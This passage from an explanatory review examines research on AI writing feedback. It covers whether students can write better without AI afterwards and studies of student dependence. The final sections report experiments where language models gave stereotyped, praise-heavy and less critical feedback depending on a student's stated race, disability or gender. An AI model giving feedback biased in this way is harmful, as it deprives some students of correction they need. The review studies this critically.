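The model is compatible with Fan and colleagues' results, since Lira and colleagues agree that AI is a crutch when it replaces effort without improving the learning experience. A student who pastes in an example sentence without studying it saves effort but learns little. How much students learn therefore depends largely on how closely they look at what they accept.

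### Accepting bad advice

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested this by giving students suggestions that they should have rejected. Students in a data science course at an American university spent 20 minutes writing a short proposal for analysing educational data. GPT-4.1 then produced eight suggestions for each proposal, four sound and four deliberately flawed:

- One recommended a made-up or misapplied theory, with references that did not exist.
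- One proposed adding an irrelevant source of data.
- One drew an illogical conclusion from the possible results.
- One moved the hypothesis behind a long background section, which doesn't suit a short proposal.

The students saw all eight suggestions at once, with a note that AI content can include mistakes. In the main comparison of 129 students, 65 only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the other 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision. The model then rewrote the proposal to include whatever the student had accepted, so the students did none of the rewriting.

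| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Having to give a reason reduced students' acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points but did not reduce their acceptance of sound ones, so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious. The drop in the number of students who accepted everything is consistent with this, but it was not quite statistically significant.

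Making students decide on each suggestion separately did not seem to help. In a third group, which could accept all eight suggestions at once, 32% did so. Among students who had to decide one by one, 31% still accepted all eight. Those who did took a median of 53 seconds, or less than seven seconds per suggestion, compared with two minutes for the rest of their group.

### The reasons students gave

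Tao and colleagues also read the 256 reasons that the 64 students wrote about the flawed suggestions. The most common type of reason for accepting one was vague approval, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Other students relied on a rule of thumb, such as "extra evidence" is "always nice", without asking whether this evidence was any good. Some repeated the benefits listed in the model's output, such as better flow.

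Students who rejected a flawed suggestion had not always found the flaw. Only 14 of the 64 mentioned a factual problem with the made-up theory or its references. Twenty-four objected that the theory contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. These students were right to reject the theory, but they might well have accepted an equally fictitious one that supported their side. Students did better with the illogical conclusion, where 22 identified the faulty reasoning.

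Of the five steps, these students made the choice but skipped the diagnosis. Students who must give a reason will stop to think, but they still need to know the subject to recognise an invented theory. Tao and colleagues therefore suspect that written reasons mostly help students who already know the subject, which could widen the gap between strong and weak students. They could not test this because the activity was anonymous.

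The acceptance rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because half of the suggestions were bad, far more than a student would normally get from a current model. The comparison between the groups is more informative, but part of the effect could have come from the extra time spent writing a reason, or from students taking the request for one as a hint that something was wrong. The researchers did not check whether the revised proposals were better or whether the students judged later suggestions more carefully. The activity was also ungraded, and some students gave "Not really necessary" as their reason for rejecting every flawed suggestion.

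### Thirteen assignments with AI feedback

Showing what happens when students get AI feedback week after week takes more than a single class activity. In *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026) followed 283 first-year humanities students at an Estonian university through 13 assignments in autumn 2025. For each assignment, students wrote an essay of 300 to 350 words reflecting on the week's lecture, used a shared prompt to get a paragraph of feedback from a chatbot of their choice, and wrote a sentence or two on whether the feedback was useful. This produced 2,988 complete sets of essay, feedback and evaluation.

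The students found the feedback helpful in 57% of cases, partly helpful in 34% and unhelpful in 9%. They became less impressed over the semester. In the first assignment, 67% of their verdicts were mainly about getting usable suggestions or a clear next step; by the thirteenth, 43% were. Complaints that the chatbot had misread the essay or the task peaked at 19% in the twelfth assignment. Karjus and colleagues cannot tell whether the students had become better judges of feedback or were just tired of the exercise.

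The essays hardly changed. About 94% remained descriptive, meaning that students connected the lecture to their own experience but rarely considered another point of view. Students who found the feedback helpful did not write a deeper essay the next time. This is less surprising because the assignment required students to judge the feedback but not to use it or revise their essays, and 70% of submissions got full marks anyway.

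Karjus and colleagues then ran the essays through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text is AI-generated. It classed 60% of the essays as likely human-written, 28% as likely AI-generated and 12% as mixed. The share of likely AI-generated essays rose from 8.5% in the first assignment to 40.3% in the last. The course never banned students from using AI to write the essays, but it encouraged them to write on their own and taught them about the harms of relying on AI too much.

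The detector's results are estimates, and they are less certain because Pangram does not officially support Estonian. In a small check, it correctly sorted 25 human texts and 25 generated ones. But when the researchers had GPT-5.5 lightly edit the human texts, Pangram classed only one of the 25 as mixed. The 60% may therefore include many essays that students wrote themselves and then polished with AI.

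About half of the few essays that went deeper were also likely written by AI. A teacher who graded only the essays could have mistaken some of these AI-written essays for the best evidence of learning in the course.

No comparison class wrote the same 13 essays without AI feedback, so it is unclear whether the feedback led students to let AI write the essays too. Karjus and colleagues suggest that when a course approves AI for one part of a repetitive task, students may start using it for the other parts. But students might have turned to AI just as often without the feedback, as the semester wore on and they discovered how easy it was to get full marks.

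### Frequent use and dependence

The Estonian students all had to use AI feedback equally often, yet even in the last assignment the detector classed only 40% of their essays as likely generated. How often students use a tutor is therefore a poor guide to whether they depend on it. Dependence means the help replaces practice the student needed. A student who asks for criticism of every draft and then does the rewriting herself may use the tutor daily without becoming dependent, while one who uses it only twice a term, to get conclusions she can't write, misses the practice she needs.

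*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) describes students who pasted their own drafts into a chatbot and asked for a critique rather than edits, or offered their own interpretation and asked whether it was right. Only 10 of the 36 students in the study engaged this deeply.

Repeated use may even help students notice problems by themselves. In *Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool* (2026), a student who had been using VISAR, an AI planning and feedback tool, said they could now see mismatches in their writing "even if I'm not using VISAR". That is the opposite of dependence, but it is one student's impression, not a test result, and the students had used the tool for only a week.

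Frequent use can turn into dependence. People tend to offload more than they need to, and they offload more if they were allowed to before, according to research on memory reminders cited in *Get the unbalance right*. A student who has accepted rewrites all term might keep accepting them even for sentences she could easily fix herself. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people in which those who had used AI were more likely to give up when they had to work without it.

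Surveys that link frequent chatbot use to weaker independence are harder to interpret. Yan and colleagues cite a finding that undergraduates who often used chatbots reported less autonomy in their learning, but students who already felt less able to work alone may have used chatbots more. Yan and colleagues also cite Fan and colleagues' experiment as evidence about frequent use, although its participants had ChatGPT for only an hour.

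To find out whether Leon depends on his AI tutor, his teacher could hand him a classmate's paragraph on paper and ask him what is wrong with it. She would learn little from counting how often he logs in.

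## What students can write once the AI is taken away

Hardly any of the experiments described so far tested students on new writing without the AI, and the studies that have tested people without it have had mixed results. German teenagers who had received AI feedback wrote no better on a new topic. American adults and undergraduates wrote somewhat better after using AI. In the largest study, Chinese teenagers who had started using AI did much worse in their exams.

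### Better revisions, but no better on a new topic

In *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom* (Meyer, Jansen and colleagues, 2024), 459 upper secondary students wrote an argumentative essay in English, a foreign language for them, and then revised it. One group revised with feedback from GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and the other revised without feedback.

A scoring program graded the revisions, and the group with AI feedback scored higher by d = 0.19. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores are spread. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. A d of 0.19 means that the average student with feedback did better than about 58% of the students without it. Students with feedback also felt more motivated (d = 0.36) and reported more positive emotions (d = 0.34).

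When the students then wrote about a new topic, those who had received AI feedback did no better than the others, according to The Hechinger Report, an American education news site. Of the tests in this section, this one is the most similar to Leon's handwritten paragraph about the library, because the students had received comments on one essay and then had to write another.

AI feedback may still teach students something. With about 200 students in one group and 250 in the other, chance could move the difference by nearly 0.2 in either direction. If half of the small gain from revision had carried over, the experiment would probably not have detected it. The students also received feedback only once, and few teachers would expect one set of comments to change how a teenager writes. No group received comments from a teacher, so the experiment can't show whether those would have done any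 better.

The 2026 meta-analysis *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?* pooled 33 studies of automated feedback published between 2011 and 2024. Pooling gives a more precise answer than a single experiment, though here mostly about older tools. Overall, students who received the feedback wrote better by 0.36, on a scale almost identical to d. Their grammar and spelling improved by 0.31 at first, but the gain was gone in later tests (−0.02). The gain in structure, content and coherence was also 0.31 at first, and 0.54 in later tests.

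The deeper improvements lasted, which is surprising because older tools mostly corrected language. However, the early and late averages may come from different studies, so the rise from 0.31 to 0.54 may not mean that students kept improving after the feedback stopped. The effect of ChatGPT's feedback was not statistically significant, but neither were the differences between tools, so this is not evidence that ChatGPT teaches less than Grammarly. The researchers describe the transfer to new writing tasks as small.

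### Adults who practised cover letters

The clearest evidence that people can learn to write from AI comes from the cover-letter experiments by Lira and colleagues. In the first, 2,238 adults took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing. One group then practiced improving a badly written cover letter with a tool that instantly rewrote it according to the principles. Another group worked on the letter alone, and a third skipped the practice.

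Everyone then had seven minutes to rewrite a different bad letter without AI, on a page that blocked copying and pasting. Those who had practised with AI did better than those who had practised alone (d = 0.38) and those who had not practised (d = 0.47). A day later, 87% of the participants took another test without AI, and the AI group still did better than the group that had practised alone (d = 0.41). With an effect of that size, the average person who had practised with AI wrote a better letter than about 66% of those who had practised alone.

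Practising alone, by contrast, seems to have taught people almost nothing. On the second day, those who had practised alone did no better than those who had skipped practice (d = 0.05). They had practised for only about four minutes, and their only guidance was a single AI-generated suggestion afterwards. The AI tool was therefore compared with a weak form of practice. If four minutes of solo practice teach nothing, someone who lets AI do most of the work in that time loses no learning.

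The scoring may have favoured the AI group too. GPT-4o graded each letter on the same five principles that the tool applied, so people who had picked up the tool's habits would score well even if employers didn't care about those habits. Lira and colleagues checked for this and found that GPT-4o's scores agreed with human ratings about as closely as two human raters agreed with each other. They also showed people pairs of letters and asked which applicant they would rather interview. The AI group still had an advantage, but it looks more modest on this measure, with people choosing its letters 54% of the time and letters from the group that had practised alone 50% of the time.

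#### The comparison with human editors

In another experiment, 2,997 adults improved a letter on their own and came back the next day to revise it. Some used the AI tool and some searched Google for examples and tips. The rest received comments and a rewritten version from one of 49 professional editors, who had an average of 25 years' experience.

In the unaided test that followed, the AI group beat the Google group by 0.46 and the editors' group by 0.20. But when people chose whom to interview, they picked letters from the AI and editor groups equally often, at 51%. The safest reading is that the tool taught this skill about as well as a professional editor did, and it costs almost nothing to run. Lira and colleagues also described the experiment to 150 other people, who predicted that the editors would help more and were willing to pay more for them.

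The editors supplied a finished rewrite as well as comments, so the study did not compare feedback with suggested text. Both groups saw a better version of their own letter, and both GPT-4o and human raters judged the AI's versions better than the editors'.

#### Learning from an example alone

In a third experiment, with 2,003 adults, people who only looked at an AI-revised letter learned as much as those who practised with the tool. They could not edit the letter, typed nothing during practice and spent over two minutes less on it.

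In the unaided test, they were within 0.03 of those who had practised with the tool and 0.37 ahead of those who had practised alone. A day later, they were still 0.32 ahead of those who had practised alone.

These findings concern a different kind of help from the comments Leon might get on his paragraph, and a different kind of learner. The participants averaged between 36 and 42 years old, about three-quarters had college degrees, and more than nine in ten were at least somewhat motivated to improve their writing. The test was very similar to the practice, since people rewrote another bad cover letter using the same five principles. They used the tool only once. Lira and colleagues say the benefit might shrink or even reverse with repeated use, and that pressure to perform could reduce it.

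### Undergraduates, a week later

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, waited longer before testing people and asked them to write their own essays. In spring 2025 they brought 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont into computer labs. Each student got a technical topic that most of them knew little about: blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. They had 35 minutes to learn about it and write an analytical essay of about 500 words.

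In half of the labs, students could use any AI tool however they liked, and each computer had a ChatGPT account already open. In the other half, the researchers banned AI, and students used sources such as Google and Wikipedia. About a week later, 204 of the students returned and spent 20 minutes writing a second essay, without AI or any other resources, on a different question about the same topic. They had not known there would be a second test.

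A language model and people with postgraduate degrees graded the essays, and the researchers averaged their scores. The first essays differed little between the groups. The overall rating was 0.17 SD higher with AI, but this could easily have been chance. In the unaided essays a week later, the students who had been free to use AI scored 0.30 SD higher for style and clarity and 0.26 SD higher for relevance to the question. Their overall rating was 0.20 SD higher, which again could have been chance. Their smaller advantages in accuracy, evidence and organization could also have been chance.

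Testing six ratings makes it more likely that one or two will look significant by chance, although all six pointed the same way. The result for the first essays also differs between versions of the paper. In March 2026, Contractor and Reyes reported that graders had rated the essays written with AI as better, but in the July version they report little change. Students do seem to have written the unaided essays without AI, since the detector Pangram flagged no more AI text in one group's essays than in the other's.

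The larger problem is that both essays were about the same topic. Students who had been allowed to use AI knew more about it a week later, scoring 0.27 SD higher on a multiple-choice test. A student who understands carbon capture will write a more relevant essay about it, and probably a clearer one, without having become a better writer. The researchers would have needed an essay on a topic nobody had studied to separate writing skill from knowledge of the topic.

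Few of the students used ChatGPT as a writing tutor. Of those allowed to use AI, 57% asked it to explain concepts, 31% to draft text, and 17% to summarize the reading. So the study is better evidence about learning a subject with AI than about getting comments on a draft.

#### Explaining or drafting

Contractor and Reyes also used a language model to sort the ChatGPT conversations by whether students worked with the AI or had it do the work for them. Of the students who used ChatGPT, 49% only worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations. Another 32% only had it do the work for them, mostly drafting or editing the essay. The rest did both or chatted about something else.

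| Overall essay quality, compared with students who had no AI | First essay | Unaided essay a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Students who worked with ChatGPT | +0.05 SD | +0.22 SD |
| Students who had it do the work | +0.54 SD | +0.02 SD |

A teacher who saw only the first essays would have thought the second group was doing far better, but that advantage disappeared when the group no longer had ChatGPT. The first group later did better by 0.22 SD, but this difference was not statistically significant, and both groups were small. About 70 students used the accounts, which leaves roughly 35 in one group and 23 in the other.

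The students also chose for themselves how to use ChatGPT. Those who had it do the work spent less time on the task and a smaller share of that time reading, so they may have cared less about the topic. If so, forcing them to ask for explanations might not have helped them much. They gained nothing lasting for their writing, but in this one session they also ended up no worse than the students without AI.

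### Exam scores in a Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) reports much worse results from a county of more than a million people in central China. The study analysed 30 months of school records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12. The records covered weekly homework, including how long it took, and monthly closed-book exams in up to nine subjects. In June 2025 the local education authority asked the students when they had started using generative AI, and about 80% had already started.

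Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so simply comparing users with non-users could be misleading. For example, if weaker students were more likely to take up AI, users would have lower scores even if AI did them no harm. Strömberg and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's scores changed rather than their final scores.

As an invented example, suppose students who started using AI in January averaged 102 in their December exams and 84 in June, while students who never used AI went from 100 to 101. The users' average fell by 18 points and the others' rose by 1, so the estimated effect of AI is −19 points. The users' slight head start doesn't affect this estimate, and neither would a harder June exam, because it would lower both groups' scores. Strömberg and colleagues made this comparison separately for the students who started in each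 month, then averaged the results.

The method works only if the scores of students who used AI would otherwise have changed in the same way as the scores of students who never did. No one can observe this directly, but in the ten months before the first group started using AI, the two groups' scores were almost identical and moved together.

Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher than they would otherwise have been, and their exam scores were 20% lower. Each homework assignment took them 45 minutes instead of 64. Scores on high-stakes entrance exams fell more slowly because those exams cover several years of material. Among students who had used AI for at least two years, scores were 24% lower on the high school entrance exam and 18% lower on the college one.

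#### How far to trust the estimate

The students reported from memory when they had started using AI, which for some was more than two years earlier. Teachers told them to look up the registration dates in their AI apps, but the researchers couldn't check whether they did. If many students had given dates that were too late, their exam scores would have started falling before those dates, and this did not happen. If they gave dates that were too early, perhaps because they registered and then forgot about the app, the harm would seem to build up more slowly than it did. Neither mistake would easily produce a large loss where there was none.

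A more serious worry is that something else changed at the same time. For example, a student who is losing interest in school might start using AI and stop studying in the same month. Strömberg and colleagues answer that such students' scores should also have collapsed in 2022 or 2023, when hardly anyone in the county used AI. But they found only five students not using AI whose average scores fell by more than 20% in six months. Lost interest is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, although smaller changes of this kind could still inflate the estimate.

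The size of the effect is a reason for caution. A 20% drop in average exam scores is 1.4 SD in this sample. That figure is large partly because averaging over many subjects narrows the spread of scores, but the loss in mathematics alone was still 0.84 SD. Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 randomised trials in education in which the median effect was 0.10 SD. The time saved on homework is also too small to explain the loss, at only 5% or 6% of the students' weekly study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework teaches more per hour than other kinds of study, and that students who hand their weekend homework to AI probably do the same with other work.

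Several details do support their explanation. Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost 5%, while those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%. After more than five months of AI use, 81% of users were finishing their homework in under 50 minutes, faster than nearly anyone without AI, and getting high marks for it. These students accounted for most of the losses. Users who still spent as long on homework as non-users also roughly matched them in exams, even though their higher homework scores suggest that they were using AI too.

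The losses have shrunk over time. Five months after starting to use AI, students had lost around 25% in early 2023, but 16% by June 2025. The same decline appears among a fixed group of early users, so students or teachers may have been adapting.

#### What it says about writing

The losses were smallest in languages, at 9% for Chinese and 17% for English, compared with about 22% for science and mathematics subjects and 27% for social sciences. Students reported using AI about as often for Chinese as for social sciences, so less frequent use can't explain the smaller loss in Chinese. Teenagers read and speak their own language all day outside their homework, which may have protected them.

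But even the results for Chinese and English come from exams in the whole subject, and Strömberg and colleagues did not analyse essays separately, so the results do not measure writing specifically. The students mostly used general apps such as Doubao and DeepSeek, for whatever they liked. Some may have asked for comments on their drafts, but the survey did not ask about that. The study measures what happened when teenagers gained access to software that could do their homework, and most of them seem to have used it that way. This is relevant to AI writing tutors because many students get their feedback from the same chatbots that would write the essay for them, but it is very little evidence about tools that only comment.

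### A mathematics trial in Turkey and an essay study at MIT

A randomised trial in Turkey makes the Chinese result more believable. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave about a thousand high school students mathematics problems to practise, and let some of them use a version of GPT-4 that would tell them the answers. These students solved more of the practice problems than students without AI. But in a closed-book exam in the same 90-minute session, they scored 17% lower, as Strömberg and colleagues report, and did not realise that they had learned less. Because the researchers assigned AI access at random, lost interest in school can't explain the difference. The loss was 0.19 standard deviations, far smaller than the one in China.

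Because it tested only mathematics, the trial says little about essays.

A much better-known study from MIT did involve essays. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues assigned 54 students to write with ChatGPT, with Google or with no tools, 18 in each group, while measuring their brain activity. The students with ChatGPT showed less connectivity between parts of the brain and were less likely to be able to quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in. But as Lira and colleagues point out, the researchers did not test how well the students could write without AI. A student who can't quote their own essay probably didn't write much of it, so the result is good evidence of lost practice, but it doesn't measure skill.

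### Why the results differ

The studies differ in so many ways that almost any single difference could seem to explain their results.

| People | What the AI did | What the comparison group did | When the test took place | Difference without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German teenagers | Commented on a draft | Revised without feedback | On the next essay | None found |
| American adults | Rewrote a cover letter | Rewrote it alone | The same day and the next | +0.38 and +0.41 SD |
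| American undergraduates | Explained, drafted or summarised | Read and searched without AI | A week later | +0.20 SD, uncertain |
| Turkish teenagers | Gave answers in mathematics | Practised without AI | In the same session | −0.19 SD |
| Chinese teenagers | Whatever they asked, mostly homework | Did homework without AI | After 6 to 10 months | −1.4 SD |

#### Age

Adults and undergraduates gained, while teenagers gained nothing or lost. In the Chinese data, exam scores also fell more in lower secondary school (24%) than in upper secondary school (17%). But teachers told Strömberg and colleagues that the older students had more supervised work and used AI less freely, so the younger ones may just have had more chances to let AI do their homework.

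Teenagers can also gain from AI under other conditions. Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments, most of them not about writing, and found an average gain of 0.18 SD. Among the positive results, test scores rose by 0.21 to 0.26 SD in lessons where teachers guided students' practice with a chatbot, including after-school English classes in Nigeria. Age probably matters, mainly because younger students are worse at judging what they are missing, but it can't be the whole explanation.

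The results also show no consistent pattern by student ability. At Middlebury, the students with the lowest grades gained least on the knowledge test, while in China the strongest students lost most. Lira and colleagues found that weak and strong writers benefited about equally.

#### Task

The skill being learned seems to affect the size of the result more than whether it is a gain or a loss. Seeing finished work probably teaches people more about writing than about mathematics, which fits the smaller losses in Chinese and English than in mathematics.

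The measured gain also depends on how closely the test resembles the practice. The adults practised on one cover letter and took the test on another, and the undergraduates wrote about the same topic twice. The German students had to change topics and showed no gain. The adults might not have improved either if their second test had been a persuasive essay. "Less is more" would still have been good advice, but the revised letters would not have taught them how to build an argument.

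#### Duration

The gains appeared within a week and the largest losses appeared after months, which suggests that AI might help at first and do harm later. Strömberg and colleagues argue that short experiments underestimate the long-run harm, because exam scores in their data took about six months to reach their lowest point.

The Turkish students, however, fell behind within 90 minutes, so harm doesn't have to take months. Strömberg and colleagues think it took longer in China because students there first had to work out how to get their homework done with a general app, whereas the Turkish students' system was already loaded with their problems. On this view, the harm was delayed until the Chinese students learned to avoid the work. A student who kept doing the work might never reach that point, but no experiment here followed such students for months.

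#### What the AI replaced

A better explanation starts with the comparison groups. In the cover-letter experiments, four minutes of practice alone produced no detectable learning, so any useful example was an improvement. In China, the comparison group spent an hour on homework for each assignment, week after week, and then had it marked, so students who skipped most of that work could lose a lot of learning.

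In a newer German experiment, *AI feedback effects on argumentative writing* (Jansen, Pünjer and colleagues, 2026), 801 students wrote two argumentative texts. For the second, some received AI feedback and the others received prompts to assess their own writing. AI feedback helped the weaker writers most, while the prompts helped the stronger ones most. AI feedback might have looked good for everyone if the comparison group had received no help, as in the 2024 experiment. Both groups had help while working on the second text, so the experiment does not show what they could have written alone.

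The time people spent also fits this explanation. The undergraduates with ChatGPT spent as long on the task as those without it, because they were in a lab with little else to do, but they wrote less and read more. The adults with the AI tool finished their practice less than half a minute sooner than those working alone. In China, AI cut homework time by almost a third. Contractor and Reyes warn that their results hold time constant, and that students who use AI to finish early may learn less overall even if they learn more per minute.

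Time spent doesn't fully explain how much people learned, though. The adults who only looked at a revised letter spent the least time but learned as much as those who used the tool.

#### Type of use

Contractor and Reyes think that how students use AI explains much of the disagreement. In their view, students learn when AI supports their effort but not when it replaces it. The split at Middlebury, the fast homework in China and the answers in Turkey are all consistent with this. But the students in the first two cases chose how to use AI, so the differences might come from the students themselves.

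In the cover-letter experiments, people learned even though the tool did nearly all of the work, so the distinction between asking for an explanation and asking for a draft is too simple. The adults had just learned five principles before they saw a letter that applied them. In the first experiment, most of those who practised with the tool spent over three minutes on the task, and 95% changed the AI's version before submitting it, so few simply copied the rewrite. A teenager with homework due tomorrow has a strong incentive to copy it, and could use the tool to avoid learning.

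This account fits all five results, but it was proposed after them, so testing it would take a new experiment. Researchers could give students the same suggested text and vary only whether they can hand it in for a grade. If the account is right, the students who can't hand it in should write better afterwards.

The evidence that applies to Leon is thinner than the number of studies suggests. He is about the same age as the younger Chinese students, who lost the most, but he wants comments on a draft, as the German students had. Those students revised better but wrote their next essay no better than anyone else. None of these experiments gave students of Leon's age feedback on their drafts for a whole term and then had them write alone.

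## How feedback can reproduce stereotypes about students

The experiments on learning compared groups of students but did not check whether the AI gave everyone in a group the same help. If a tutor's instructions mention that Leon is Black, or that he has a learning disability, the tutor may comment differently on the same paragraph.

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026), a Stanford University study, tested whether feedback reproduces stereotypes by giving language models the same 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders with different descriptions of the student. Half the essays were letters to a principal about whether the school should require community service, and half argued that a hill on Mars that looks like a face is a natural landform. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the feedback.

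The researchers instructed each model to act as a middle school English teacher and write comments that would "best address the student's needs". They then added one sentence about the student, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino." Eight of these sentences described students whom schools tend to stereotype or expect less of, and four described a White, male, motivated or high-achieving student for comparison. One more version left this sentence out, so each model commented on each essay 13 times, for a total of 31,200 sets of feedback.

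Because the essays stayed the same, any consistent difference in the feedback must come from the added sentence. But the rest of the instructions may have made the difference larger, because asking for feedback suited to a student's needs and then mentioning only her race encourages the model to use it.

### How the researchers found the words that changed

The researchers looked for words that appeared unusually often with each description. For example, they compared feedback to Black, Hispanic and Asian students with feedback to White students, and feedback to English learners with feedback written without a description of the student.

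The odds of a word are the number of times it appears divided by the number of all other words. Suppose "powerful" appears 60 times in 20,000 words of feedback to Black students and 20 times in 20,000 words of feedback to White students. (These numbers are invented.) The log-odds ratio is the difference between the logarithms of the two odds:

ln(60/19,940) − ln(20/19,980) ≈ 1.10

A word that is equally common in both would get 0. But a word that appears three times in one and once in the other would also get 1.10, and that could easily be luck. The researchers therefore divided each result by its standard error, which for "powerful" is roughly the square root of 1/60 + 1/20, or 0.26. This gives "powerful" a z-score of about 4.3, while the rarer word gets less than 1. They kept words that appeared at least 30 times and had a z-score beyond 1.96, the usual cut-off for statistical significance.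 (Their full method also adjusts the counts by how common each word is in all the feedback, which keeps rare words from getting extreme scores.)

The researchers then removed very common words and words about the essay topics. From the remaining words that stood out for more than one model, they kept the 20 or so with the highest z-scores. The list for Black students includes "powerful", "systemic", "stereotype", "experience", "great" and "our".

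A second measure, concentration, is the percentage of words in the feedback that come from such a list, again excluding common words and topic words. When the instructions didn't describe the student, words from the Black students' list made up 1.04% of the feedback. Saying that the student was Black raised this to 2.91%, nearly three times as much. Saying that the student was White also raised it, from 1.04% to 1.39%, so mentioning any race seems to bring out some of this language.

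In feedback with 100 counted words, the number of listed words rises from about one to three. A teacher who read only Leon's feedback would probably not notice anything odd.

The concentration measure somewhat overstates the effect. The researchers chose the words because they were common in this feedback, then measured their frequency in the same feedback, so some of the rise comes from how the words were selected. Measuring them in feedback on a second set of essays would have avoided this. The measure also counts "great" and "stereotype" equally, so it doesn't separate compliments from clichés about race.

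### What different students would have read

The table shows the concentration of typical words for each description. Each row uses its own word list, so comparisons between rows mean little.

| Description | Some typical words | No description | With this description | With the comparison description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English learner | formal, spelling, verb | 4.9% | 8.7% | – |
| Learning disability | try, easier, shorter | 3.3% | 6.6% | – |
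| Low achiever | should, error, unclear | 10.6% | 13.0% | 6.4% (high achiever) |
| Black | powerful, systemic, our | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.4% (White) |
| Hispanic | English, family, cultural | 1.7% | 3.7% | 2.0% (White) |
| Asian | respect, academic, mindful | 2.4% | 3.9% | 2.8% (White) |
| Female | love, feel, empathy | 6.1% | 6.7% | 5.7% (male) |
| Unmotivated | let's, great, start | 5.8% | 10.1% | 6.8% (motivated) |

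When a student was described as an English learner, the models made more comments such as "The correct spelling is 'technology'" and used words such as "evidence", "reasoning" and "counterargument" less often. When they were given no description of the student, a typical comment was "Consider adding more specific examples or evidence to strengthen this claim." The essays had the same errors and gaps in both cases, but the models commented on different ones.

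Feedback to students with learning disabilities was friendly and simple, often beginning with praise and then asking for shorter sentences. Low achievers got brief corrections, such as "This sentence is unclear and contains a spelling error." High achievers were invited more often to go further, with comments such as "Consider expanding on this thought to address potential counterarguments."

In feedback to Black students, the models often praised personal experience ("Your personal story is powerful!") and in one comment suggested writing about "young Black leaders". The models were more likely to tell White students to present "factual evidence to support your claim instead of personal opinion". The advice to White students is more useful for a persuasive essay that a teacher will grade on its evidence.

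Hispanic students got reminders about correct English, although the description gave no information about their language. They also got references to family, as in one comment where GPT-4o suggested the wording "other important things to do, like family responsibilities". A student could paste this stereotype about herself into her own essay. An Asian student read that capitalising "I" would "show self-respect and attention to detail".

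Girls got more affectionate feedback, such as "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!", and GPT-3.5 wrote "girls like us". Boys got more requests for evidence and reasoning. The difference in concentration was smaller for gender than for any other description.

The researchers chose these comments to illustrate the word lists, and the comments come from different models, so the contrasts look sharper than they would in a typical pair of replies. The lists also don't always support the researchers' interpretation. They write that the feedback assumed limited English from Black students, Hispanic students and English learners. But "spelling", "grammar" and "correct" were rarer in feedback to Black students than in feedback to White students. Only "polished" fits the claim, because it was more common. The problem for Black students seems instead to have been that they got less criticism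 of any kind.

### When praise takes the place of criticism

The words "spelling", "grammar", "evidence", "claim", "specific" and "unclear" appeared less often in feedback for Black students, while "great" and "excellent" appeared more often. Tan, Phalen and Demszky connect this with two biases that psychologists have found in people. Positive feedback bias is the tendency to give minority students more praise and less criticism for equivalent work. Feedback withholding bias is the tendency to leave out criticism, whether or not praise replaces it.

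Suppose a tutor tells Leon that his cousin's experience is powerful and could inspire his classmates. He may enjoy the praise, but his paragraph still ends with the wrong conclusion. A classmate who hears that her last sentence doesn't match her first can fix it, and may check for the same problem next time. If a student's race affects whether they get praise or a correction, some students get fewer chances to improve. After hearing about the study, Tanya Baker, who directs the National Writing Project, worried that Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn", according to The Hechinger Report.

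In a demonstration for *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), ChatGPT gave a third-grade essay a higher score when told the student was White than when told the student was Black. Chatbots can give the same essay different scores even when the instructions are the same, so this single example doesn't show that race caused the difference, but it is a reason to test further.

#### The same bias in teachers

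Psychologists found these biases in people well before chatbots existed. *Students' Race and Teachers' Social Support Affect the Positive Feedback Bias* (Harber, Gorman and colleagues, 2012) tested for them in 113 white public school teachers from two districts (Live Science, *'Positive Bias' May Be Hurting Minority Students*). The teachers commented on a poor essay written by the researchers, but believed a real student would read their comments (Rutgers, *Are Some Teachers Hurting Students With Too Much Praise?*). They gave more praise and less criticism when they thought the student was Black or Latino.

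For Black students, the bias depended on how much support teachers had from their colleagues and administrators, but for Latino students it did not. The researchers thought teachers were overcompensating to avoid looking biased, according to Education Week (2012).

In *The feedback withholding bias*, Croft and Schmader (2012) found that people can criticize a minority student's writing less without praising it more. Participants highlighted good and bad writing in an essay they believed was by either a White or a minority student. In the second of two experiments, they marked as much good writing for a Black student as for a White one, but less bad writing. The effect was strongest among people who wanted to avoid appearing prejudiced but had little personal motivation to avoid prejudice.

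A language model has no reputation to protect, so this explanation can't apply to it directly. Mei Tan told The Hechinger Report that the models "are picking up on the biases that humans exhibit", since companies train them on vast amounts of human writing. Tan's explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test what caused the pattern.

A tutor can be considerate without leaving out criticism. In two experiments by Cohen, Steele and Ross, Black students responded less favourably than White students to criticism on its own. When the feedback also said that the standards were high and assured the student that they could meet them, Black students responded as positively as White students. Students in both groups also identified more with the skills involved. A tutor could therefore give every student this kind of feedback without knowing anyone's race.

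### When the model knows only a name

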